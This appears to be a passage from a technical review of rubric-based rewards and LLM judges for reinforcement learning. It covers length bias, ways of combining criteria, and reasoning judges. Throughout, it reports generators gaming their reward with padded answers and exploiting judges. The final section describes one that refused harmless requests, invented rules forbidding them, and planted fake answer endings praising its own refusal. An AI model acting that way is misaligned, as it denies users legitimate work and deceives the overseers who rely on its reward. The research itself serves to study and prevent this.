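A language model does not get tired, so "effort" here stands for other ways in which the qualities of an answer compete. Covering more points makes an answer less concise, and it also puts accuracy at risk because each added claim may be wrong. If a tenth of a generator's claims are false, an answer with 10 claims contains one error on average and has a 35 percent chance of containing none. With 30 claims, the average rises to three errors and the chance of none falls to 4 percent, although the generator is just as reliable on each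 claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a case of this in a commercial model. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3 percent less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

### The same answers judged with and without the rubric

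Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of exploitation in their medical run with the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, where false credit was comparatively low. They compared answers from the fully trained generator with those from the untrained one on 500 prompts. The three panel models compared the answers first with the rubric and then without it. Without the rubric, they judged each pair in both orders and rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

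With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained generator on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained generator on 78.4 percent. On 432 prompts a majority of the panel chose a winner both times, and on 304 of these the trained generator won with the rubric and lost without it. (These 432 prompts give slightly different overall percentages, 86 and 82, perhaps because of how ties were counted.)

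The table shows the average ratings without the rubric. The last two columns show the same comparison on HealthBench prompts, which the generator had not seen in training.

| Quality | Medical prompts: untrained | Medical prompts: trained | HealthBench: untrained | HealthBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
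| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

On the medical prompts, only completeness improved. Conciseness fell furthest, by 2.91 points, and all three models lowered their overall ratings. The judge is instructed to score factual correctness by the number of errors, giving a 5 for one or two incorrect claims and a 3 for three or four. A longer answer can therefore score lower on this scale even if the same share of its claims is true.

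The overall rating fell less with a stronger training judge, but it still fell. In medicine, it dropped by 2.26 points when GPT-4o-mini was the training judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, the drops were 1.65 and 0.31. Even in the science run with gpt-oss-120b, the trained generator won only 37.6 percent of comparisons made without the rubric.

### Criteria that ask for content and criteria that forbid faults

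To explain the reversal, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for these prompts by what the judge had to check. A *presence criterion* requires the answer to contain something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. An *absence criterion* requires the answer to be free of some fault, such as a false statement or invented detail. Presence criteria made up 90.2 percent of the weight, absence criteria made up 8.6 percent, and the remaining 1.1 percent fitted neither group.

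| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Presence: lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Presence: makes a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Presence: includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Presence: style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
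| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Absence: free of incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Absence: avoids a named fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The generator improved most on criteria that seem easy to satisfy. It met far more of the requirements for safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence can often satisfy, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly. Among the factual criteria, it improved more at mentioning topics than at making specific claims.

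With these weights, a generator loses little reward by neglecting faults. The improvement on presence criteria added about 13 percentage points to the reward. If the trained generator had failed every absence criterion, it would have lost only about 4 points compared with the untrained one.

The answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778 and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether these changes were correlated by comparing each prompt's answers at eight points in training with that prompt's own average. Without this step, differences between prompts hide the relationship, because hard prompts have both low rubric scores and many errors.

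Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to make more claims (0.44), including more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). This fits the arithmetic above, in which errors accumulate because the answer makes more claims. Meeting absence criteria had almost no correlation with length and a weak negative correlation with incorrect claims (−0.08).

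Mahmoud and colleagues warn that this correlation does not show that the balance of criteria caused the decline. Their method removes differences between prompts but not the shared effect of time. Any two quantities that rise during a training run will be correlated, even if neither influences the other. A causal test would involve training generators on rubrics that differ only in their balance of criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to later work.

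The HealthBench results do not fill this gap. HealthBench gives absence criteria 22.5 percent of the weight, and the reversal there was weaker. When the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained generator on 57 percent of the 718 prompts that had a winner under both methods. Mahmoud and colleagues consider the weaker reversal consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the generator was trained on the other rubrics in both cases, and ratings made without a rubric cannot depend on how HealthBench weights its criteria. A simpler explanation is that the trained generator wrote shorter answers to these prompts, averaging 3,444 characters.

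### Why faults are harder to list

Absence criteria, which check that an answer avoids specific faults, can't cover every fault. An expert can list most of what a good answer to a given question should contain, but an answer can go wrong in practically unlimited ways. It can misstate any fact or recommend any number of needless tests. Many faults also appear only during training, after the rubric has been written.

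*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B generator trained with GRPO on medical rubrics. It wrote about 10,900 characters in reply to a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever." The answer failed both of the physician-written criteria for this case, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in verbose text. The training rubrics did not penalize burying important advice, and they contained almost no criteria against needless procedures. When the researchers inserted an unwarranted high-risk test into the untrained generator's answers to 300 clinical cases, the average reward rose by 0.3 points out of 100. Paraphrasing the answers changed the average reward more, by 1.1 points.

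A general criterion can cover faults that nobody foresaw. The researchers added one to every training rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. They measured the effect with *appropriateness*, the score on physician-written HealthBench criteria kept out of training. The untrained generator scored 54.1. Training on the original rubrics lowered the score to 26.0, while training with the extra criterion lowered it only to 34.2, preventing a little under a third of the loss. Part of that benefit may come from overlap with the test, since the new criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria.

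Such criteria are also hard to judge. A judge can verify that an answer mentions a symptom by finding one passage, but to verify that it contains no false statement, the judge has to check every claim against its own knowledge. The judge in this experiment marked the general criterion as unmet on 54.0 percent of the untrained generator's answers. That rose to 81.7 percent when the researchers padded the answers with terms from the rubric, but only to 57.1 percent when they deleted the most important sentence. The judge was therefore much more sensitive to padding than to missing advice. A stronger judge reviewed a sample of the "unmet" verdicts on the untrained generator's answers and found 52.0 percent of them unwarranted.

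Absence criteria can be exploited too, because an empty answer contains no errors. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a mild form of this when training for factual consistency produced short summaries with few numbers. A rubric needs presence criteria to prevent empty answers and absence criteria to prevent bloated ones, and its weights determine how the generator balances the two.

### Adjusting scores for length

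Another way to limit padding is to correct the total score for length, which requires no list of faults. OpenAI, which created HealthBench, now does this when it reports results. The GPT-5.5 system card explains that longer answers have more chances to satisfy positive criteria, and that developers could use length to raise scores without making a model more useful. Hicks and colleagues describe the full procedure in *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a paper on a newer version of the benchmark for clinicians' questions. OpenAI ran several models at different verbosity settings, estimated how much the score rises with length, and subtracts that amount:

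adjusted score = raw score − penalty × (length in characters − 2,000) / 500

The penalty is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for its hard subset, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional, and 0.20 for the consensus subset, where recent models all score about 95. Answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use the same penalties, which they say the models' prompts do not describe. The table shows results on the main HealthBench test.

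| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The adjustment moves GPT-5.1 from first place to last and GPT-6 Astra from fourth to first. In the length analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score of the generator they trained rose from 21.2 to 30.8 while its average answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. OpenAI's penalty would reduce these scores to 20.8 and 22.2, shrinking the gain from 9.6 points to 1.4. This estimate is rough because OpenAI derived the penalty from its own models, which score much higher.

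The straight-line formula also stops working for very long answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the generator trained on the original rubrics wrote answers averaging 11,700 characters and scored 32.1 on HealthBench. The formula would subtract 58 points, leaving a score well below zero.

Length adjustment corrects for the extra credit that long answers tend to earn, but it treats padding and useful detail alike. Removing 500 characters is worth 2.99 points whether they contained a repeated disclaimer or a necessary warning that the rubric doesn't mention. That may be acceptable in a published comparison between models. In training, it would reward the generator for cutting anything the rubric leaves out, and a short answer can still contain false claims.

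### Do the judges simply prefer short answers?

The case against the trained generator depends on ratings from judges that had no rubric, and those judges may themselves have been biased. Mahmoud and colleagues included conciseness among the five qualities in their instructions, and told the judge to rate an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions may therefore explain some of the fall in the overall rating, and no people rated the same pairs as a check.

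*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison in four fields with two judges from different companies. The judges' instructions also counted unnecessary length against an answer. The table shows how often each judge preferred the untrained generator, excluding ties and pairs where the verdict changed with the order of the answers.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
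| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges preferred the untrained generator in medicine, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' finding. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained one, so they were not simply biased against rubric training. In science, they disagreed almost completely. The trained generator's science answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have judged the extra material worth including. Yet in a separate check for unhelpful or repeated material, it passed at most 1 percent of the trained answers it had preferred, compared with 35 to 42 percent of the untrained generator's answers. A preference without a rubric therefore depends on how much weight the judge gives completeness, and cannot by itself show whether an answer improved.

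As a more direct test, the researchers halved the maximum answer length during medical training, which cut the average answer by 42 percent, to 6,800 characters. If length were the main problem, appropriateness should have recovered substantially, but it rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The test is limited because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained generator's average of 3,000 characters, and because appropriateness is a score on physicians' criteria, not a preference between whole answers.

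Another generator was trained on the same criteria but received a single mark for the whole list. It scored 36.7 with answers averaging 10,700 characters. Because it scored higher than the length-limited generator while writing much more, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the medical decline to adding up separate verdicts.

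## How the criteria are combined into one reward

The usual weighted sum lets points for easy criteria make up for points lost on a critical one, and better criteria don't remove this weakness.

### One medical answer under three rules

In one training prompt from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident asks what the cause could be. The original rubric has 32 criteria. The table uses a simplified version with eight, applied to two invented answers. Answer A tells the user to seek emergency care but doesn't mention tests. Answer B covers everything except that instruction.

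| Group | Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Tells the user to get emergency care now | 10 | met | not met |
| Emergency | Lists urgent warning signs | 10 | met | met |
| Causes | Describes whiplash or muscle strain | 7 | met | met |
| Causes | Mentions possible internal injury | 8 | met | met |
| Causes | Avoids a single certain diagnosis | 9 | met | met |
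| Tests | Describes the examination and blood tests | 6 | not met | met |
| Tests | Mentions scans of the neck and abdomen | 6 | not met | met |
| Communication | Explains medical terms | 4 | met | met |
| **Weighted sum** | | 60 in total | 48/60 = 0.80 | 50/60 = 0.83 |
| **All must hold within a group** | | 60 in total | 48/60 = 0.80 | 40/60 = 0.67 |

Under the weighted sum, B wins because its 12 points for tests outweigh the 10 it loses by omitting the emergency instruction. Under the grouped rule, an answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. B then loses all 20 points for the emergency group, including those for its list of warning signs, so A wins.

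The third rule is implicit aggregation, in which the judge sees the whole list of criteria and gives a single mark. It might give A an 8 out of 10 and B a 4 because it can treat the missing instruction as decisive. It might also give weight to B's thoroughness, and the mark alone wouldn't show which consideration mattered more.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) recommends checking for this problem by calculating how much of the score an answer keeps if it fails an essential requirement and meets all the others. For the emergency instruction, the answer keeps 83 percent under the weighted sum and 67 percent under the grouped rule. Grouping limits compensation but doesn't end it, because the groups are still added together. In the grouped version of the original accident rubric, the emergency group has a weight of 59 out of 233, so an answer that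 fails it can still earn 75 percent of the reward.

### What meeting one more criterion is worth

Under a weighted sum, a small increase in the probability that the generator meets a criterion raises the expected reward by that increase times the criterion's share of the total weight. The gain doesn't depend on anything else about the answer. Correctly deciding that a patient needs emergency care therefore adds no more to the reward than including a stock reminder of the same weight, though the decision is much harder to learn.

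Grouping changes this payoff. If the generator meets each criterion independently of the others, the chance of completing a group is the product of the probabilities for its criteria. Differentiating the expected reward with respect to one of them gives

payoff of criterion i = (weight of its group / total weight) × (product of p for the other criteria in the group)

In the accident example, making answers 10 percentage points more likely to list the warning signs adds 0.017 to the expected reward under the weighted sum. Under grouping, it adds 0.030 if 90 percent of answers also tell the user to get emergency care, but only 0.003 if 10 percent do. Grouping therefore gives little reward for meeting an easy criterion alone, but more than the weighted sum does for meeting the last unmet criterion in a group.

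The formula also has a drawback. If the generator rarely meets any criterion in a group, improving on one of them barely raises the reward. And if all the sampled answers fail the group, the group gives GRPO no differences between them to reinforce.

### Why changing the weights is not enough

A developer could instead give critical criteria more weight, but the weights seem to matter less than one might expect. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained generator's HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2 to 38.8 percent. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 percent. These scores measure final quality, so they don't show how much high scores on some criteria made up for low scores on others.

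The criteria's stated weights may also differ from their real ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that return a graded score for each criterion, based on how much more probability they assign to "yes" than to "no". If answers that meet a clear criterion score 30 points higher on it than answers that don't, but the gap for a vague criterion is only 10 points, the clear criterion counts three times as much when the two have equal stated weights.

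Removing this imbalance made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent, even though the researchers used the true labels to equalize the gaps. This happened partly because stretching a small gap also stretches the noise in it. Fan and colleagues instead limit how far any one criterion can separate two answers, so an extreme score on one criterion can compensate less for failures on others. This method ranked answers better than the others they compared.

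### The same criteria, combined differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained Qwen3-4B on the same medical criteria, combined in different ways, to test whether the weighted sum causes exploitation. Each setting had three runs with different random seeds, and each run lasted 300 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty.

The evaluation measured appropriateness, the score on the physicians' held-out criteria, and *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt, which resemble the training rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded responses on both. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts on the held-out criteria was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65.

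In *ProRubric*, a language model sorts a checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that makes an answer fail the group regardless of what else it contains. In the accident case, an answer fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. A control called verbatim grouping uses the same groups but keeps the criteria's original wording.

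| Reward during training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Verbatim grouping | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark, with the list in view | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
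| ProRubric with partial credit for groups | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

Every alternative to the weighted sum did better on both measures, but all of them left appropriateness far below the untrained model's. ProRubric recovered 38 percent of the lost appropriateness and verbatim grouping 32 percent. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 under the weighted sum, to 45.8 under ProRubric and to 47.6 with one overall mark.

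The decline under ProRubric was also slower. In a repeat of the 4B runs, scored on 300 prompts, appropriateness started at 55.8. After 50 steps it had fallen to 35.9 under the weighted sum and 50.3 under ProRubric. By step 300 it was 23.8 under the weighted sum and 35.3 under ProRubric. The researchers attribute the remaining decline to the fact that ProRubric still adds across groups, which rewards extra material.

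In the better methods, the judge never scores a criterion by itself. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the improvement, since partial credit worked about as well. In the grouped runs, the judge reads a whole group of criteria and returns one verdict, although the formula suggests that a program multiplies separate verdicts. These runs therefore changed both what the judge was asked and how the reward was calculated. A judge that considers several requirements together may be harder to satisfy with a passing mention, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of preventing compensation between criteria.

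The success of one overall mark supports keeping the rubric while letting the judge weigh its criteria together. The judge that gave this mark had the full list of criteria, and none of the runs used a judge without criteria, so the result is not evidence for the plain holistic judge that rubrics were meant to replace.

### Ruling out other causes

Halving the length limit barely improved appropriateness. In a further test, the researchers limited answers from both the weighted-sum and ProRubric generators to 2,048 tokens. A judge without a rubric preferred ProRubric's answers in 83 percent of decided comparisons in medicine and 79 percent in science.

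Reweighting the criteria did not help either. The new scheme tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, about the same as with the original weights.

A KL penalty did restore appropriateness, at the expense of coverage:

| Penalty strength β | Weighted sum: appropriateness | Weighted sum: coverage | ProRubric: appropriateness | ProRubric: coverage |
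|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.0 | 32.1 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 0.005 | 25.8 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 30.2 |
| 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 48.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 53.6 | 28.4 |

The researchers conclude that the penalty restores appropriateness only by stopping the model from learning. That fits the weighted sum, but ProRubric with a β of 0.01 kept nearly half of its coverage gain and lost only 6 points of appropriateness. This may be the best compromise in the table for a developer who cares about both measures.

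The training data do not seem to be the cause. RubricHub, the source of the medical rubrics, also supplies example answers, each with the highest rubric score out of six candidates. A generator trained only to imitate these answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on coverage. But it did worse outside open-ended tasks. At the 8B size, imitation lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond by 12.0 points, while ProRubric and the weighted sum each raised it by about 7.

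Changing the evaluator affected the size of the losses more than the ranking. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the evaluator, the untrained model scored 33.7 for appropriateness and the weighted-sum model scored 14.4. Verbatim grouping (22.4) and the overall mark (21.6) scored slightly higher than ProRubric (20.3), so changing how the criteria are combined helps even without ProRubric's rewriting.

Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge, measured a much smaller fall under the weighted sum, from 78.0 to 69.8. It scored ProRubric with partial credit slightly above the untrained model, at 78.7. It was more lenient toward the weighted-sum model than toward the untrained one, crediting physicians' criteria that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected in about 45 percent of cases, compared with 27.5 percent. False credit may therefore account for some of the damage that the researchers attribute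 to addition.

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed a similar decline to faults that the rubric omits, and the two explanations are compatible. Adding the general criterion about answering appropriately raised the weighted sum's score to 34.2, ProRubric's to 43.1 and the overall mark's to 44.1. Adding the criterion and changing how the criteria are combined each raised the score, and doing both raised it most.

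### Seeing the incentive before training

A developer can look for these incentives without training a generator, by editing answers and measuring how the reward changes. The researchers made several edits to the untrained model's answers, including inserting a needless test. The table shows how each edit changed the reward, on a 100-point scale, under four of the rules.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Verbatim grouping | One overall mark | ProRubric |
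|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could score higher after losing its most important advice and gaining the name of a relevant item. The other rules mostly removed the reward for naming items. They did much less to discourage deleting the advice, which lowered the reward only slightly under any rule. The payoff formula suggests one reason, which is that if an answer already fails a group of criteria, deleting something else from that group doesn't lower the reward further.

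Rubrics in other fields reward different behavior. The next table compares the trained generators with the untrained one on four criteria that apply in every field, such as answering the main request first and leaving out unhelpful material. It also shows how much two edits raised the weighted sum before training.

| Field | Change in appropriateness: weighted sum | Change in appropriateness: ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested substance |
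|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Both edits raised the reward most in medicine, which also had the largest decline. Science criteria often require a derivation, so merely naming an item did not raise the reward, but adding correct material that nobody had requested did. In dialogue, one overall mark worked almost as well as ProRubric. In science, ProRubric recovered 7.5 points, while the overall mark and verbatim grouping each recovered at most 3.2, so the wording of the criteria mattered there as well.

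The researchers don't know why writing improved. They also note that the science rubrics had about 7.5 criteria each while the others had 27 to 32, so the differences between fields may come from the rubrics rather than the fields themselves. Users also sometimes want extra material. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad surveys of the literature, the 4B model scored higher with the weighted sum (62.9) than with ProRubric (61.1).

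### Giving some criteria a veto

A stricter rule lets one failure cancel the whole reward. Yu and colleagues' RLR³ gives an answer no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, although their results don't isolate the rule's effect. *CARE* (2026) uses vetoes specifically against reward hacking, multiplying the weighted score by 0 or 1 for each constraint meant to block an exploit. Some developers of image generators also use vetoes.

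The case for a veto is strongest when a single mistake makes the work useless. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, scores work zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. It argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm no matter how well the report is written.

A veto also makes false credit harder to exploit, because an answer with several essential faults passes only if the judge misses all of them. With yes-or-no verdicts, requiring every criterion to hold is the same as taking the lowest verdict, one of the cautious rules that worked better than the mean in Coste and colleagues' ensembles. But the judge's wrongful rejections do more harm under a veto. If it rejects 5 percent of satisfied criteria, and these errors are independent, an answer that satisfies all ten criteria in a rubric passes only about 60 percent of the time.

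The evidence is mixed on strict rules, which reward an answer only if it meets every criterion. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The strict rule scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 for rewarding the share of criteria met and 55.7 for a mixture. Their benchmark also credits only answers that meet every criterion, which favors the strict rule. When another group applied a strict rule to criteria that depend on one another, it did worse than the weighted sum.

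### Credit that depends on another criterion

A weighted sum can give undeserved credit even when the judge assesses every criterion correctly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied rubrics in which one criterion makes sense only if another holds. For example, a rubric may give credit for explaining that a potassium level of 3.9 is normal, and more credit for concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause of the symptoms. A weighted sum still gives the second credit to an answer that reaches the conclusion without the explanation. Lv and colleagues call this *false credit propagation*. It also affects penalties. For example, a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy should apply only if the patient is pregnant.

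Their remedy, GEAR, has a language model draw links between such criteria before training. If the earlier criterion fails, the later one keeps a fraction λ of its credit. This fraction is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the earlier criterion decides whether the later one applies at all. Since the judge's scores are uncertain, GEAR applies the discount gradually:

adjusted score = judge's score × [q + (1 − q)λ]

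Here q is the adjusted score of the earlier criterion. With several earlier criteria, the formula multiplies by one such bracket for each. Suppose the judge scores the conclusion about potassium at 0.9 and the explanation at 0.1. If the explanation is a strong prerequisite for the conclusion, the conclusion's score falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. GEAR then takes the usual weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

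Lv and colleagues trained two generators with GRPO, using Qwen3-8B as the training judge and the larger Qwen3-32B to evaluate the results. The table gives average scores over medical, writing and legal benchmarks, with three runs per setting.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict rule: no credit if an earlier criterion fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Conditions written into each criterion, then summed | 69.9 | 70.4 |
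| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Writing the conditions into the criteria produced about half of GEAR's gain without any new arithmetic. The links also had to be meaningful. GEAR scored 62.9 on HealthBench, but randomly rearranging the links reduced the score to 55.8, below the weighted sum's 56.7. In blind comparisons of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9 percent of those that were not ties.

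GEAR removed 96.5 percent of the credit and penalties that depended on a failed criterion, by Lv and colleagues' main measure. That measure uses the same links and the same kind of judge scores as the method, so it mostly confirms that the formula works as designed. A failed weak prerequisite leaves at least 60 percent of the later credit in place, and a failed strong one 20 percent. Such a large reduction therefore implies that most of the counted cases involved criteria that did not apply at all, or several failed prerequisites at once. On 300 human-labeled cases, the reduction was 88 percent.

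The benchmarks and human preferences measure the finished generators, and Lv and colleagues did not track a gold judge's score against the training reward. Better final answers could come from less exploitation or from a clearer training signal. GEAR also can't restore a criterion that the rubric omits. If the judge wrongly credits the earlier criterion, the later one keeps its credit too.

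## Judges that reason or explain before they score

Every rule for combining criteria depends on the accuracy of the verdicts it combines. Many false credits seem to come from careless reading, as when a judge passes an answer that meets only half of a criterion. A judge that must write out its analysis before scoring might read more carefully, but it might also write a convincing case for the wrong score.

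### Reasoning, explaining and criticizing

Reasoning judges analyze an answer before they score it. Other judges give a short explanation before or after each verdict. A *critic* writes comments for another model to use. In one set-up in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), a critic comments on a draft, the generator revises it, and a separate judge compares the two versions without seeing the comments.

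A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it. A judge's explanation can therefore affect its score only if the explanation comes first. If the prompt asks for the explanation after the score, that instruction might still affect the score.

Suppose a criterion requires a dose of 150 mEq, and an answer recommends only "a cautious initial dose". A judge that tries to quote the dose before scoring will find none. But if the answer's confident tone influences the judge, it may start by praising the answer's clinical judgment, and the rest of its analysis and its score will probably be consistent with that praise.

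Older preference reward models output only a number, so they could not reason in writing. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained a judge of mathematical solutions to answer in text. It could work through a solution before giving a verdict, or do this several times and take a majority vote. On problems harder than those it had trained on, using the judge to choose among candidate solutions raised the share of problems solved from 28 to 44.6 percent. But a judge that answers in text need not reason. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trained one without written rationales and used its confidence in the verdict as the reward.

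Reasoning judges became common in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) gives the example of RM-R1, a judge that writes its own rubric and then applies it. Such judges did well on fixed tests. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a test for bias towards long answers left a judge's verdicts unchanged 83.5 percent of the time when it reasoned first and 73.9 percent when it did not. But in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), even leading models, including the reasoning model o1, sometimes accepted answers with almost no content.

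### Training generators against reasoning judges

Fixed tests don't show what happens when a generator is trained against a judge for hundreds of steps and can learn to exploit its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. It reasoned at length about roughly 164,000 answers before scoring each from 0 to 9, and the researchers used the results to fine-tune smaller judges from the Qwen3 family.

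The non-reasoning judges learned to output the mark directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its marks, a step called *distillation*. They then trained with GRPO, where the reward for a valid mark was

1 − (judge's mark − gold mark)² / 81

The judge's penalty was about 0.01 for a mark that was off by one and 0.11 for a mark that was off by three. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish their reasoning and give a mark in the right format.

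Liu and colleagues then trained three generators (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected mark. If a judge assigned 60 percent probability to a 7 and 40 percent to an 8, the generator received 7.4.

The generators hacked every non-reasoning judge. When they were trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold judge's marks kept rising, slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then much faster. By the usual comparison with a gold judge, these generators were not hacking. Generators trained against a reasoning judge with 1.7 billion parameters reached a higher peak in gold marks than those trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size, but their marks then fell too.

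The table compares several versions of the judge. Agreement scores are computed on fixed answers, where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Generators' marks from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, not distilled | 85.1 | hacking |
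| 8B, reasoning, not distilled | 86.0 | hacking |
| 8B, distilled from brief reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | more severe hacking than with medium reasoning |
| 8B, distilled from medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | better, but below full reasoning on average |
| 4B, distilled from full reasoning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, distilled from full reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | high |

Here too, a judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers did not reliably predict the outcome of training. The two 4B reasoning judges differed in agreement by less than a point, but training against one led to hacking, while training against the other led to high scores from the gold judge. The 14B judge without rubrics agreed with the gold judge more than either 4B judge did, and it was also hacked.

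The rubric test is the most relevant to decomposed judgment. The gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the 14B judge read the list and then immediately gave one overall mark, without explanation. This hybrid method worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.73 to 60.90 before fine-tuning, but only from 87.82 to 89.72 after fine-tuning on the gold judge's marks. Generators trained against the fine-tuned judge with rubrics still received top marks from it while their gold marks showed the usual signs of hacking. The experiment did not test separate verdicts on each criterion.

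Fine-tuning the judge also mattered. When Liu and colleagues used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, without fine-tuning, the scores it gave rose quickly, but the gold judge's scores showed only limited improvement.

### How the high marks were earned

Liu and colleagues found that the Llama generator trained against the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, claiming they broke the platform's rules, and then made up a rule that forbade exactly what the user had requested. It also added text made to look like the end of the answer, followed by an assessment that praised the refusal as correct. They found the same strategy throughout more than 100 outputs they checked by hand.

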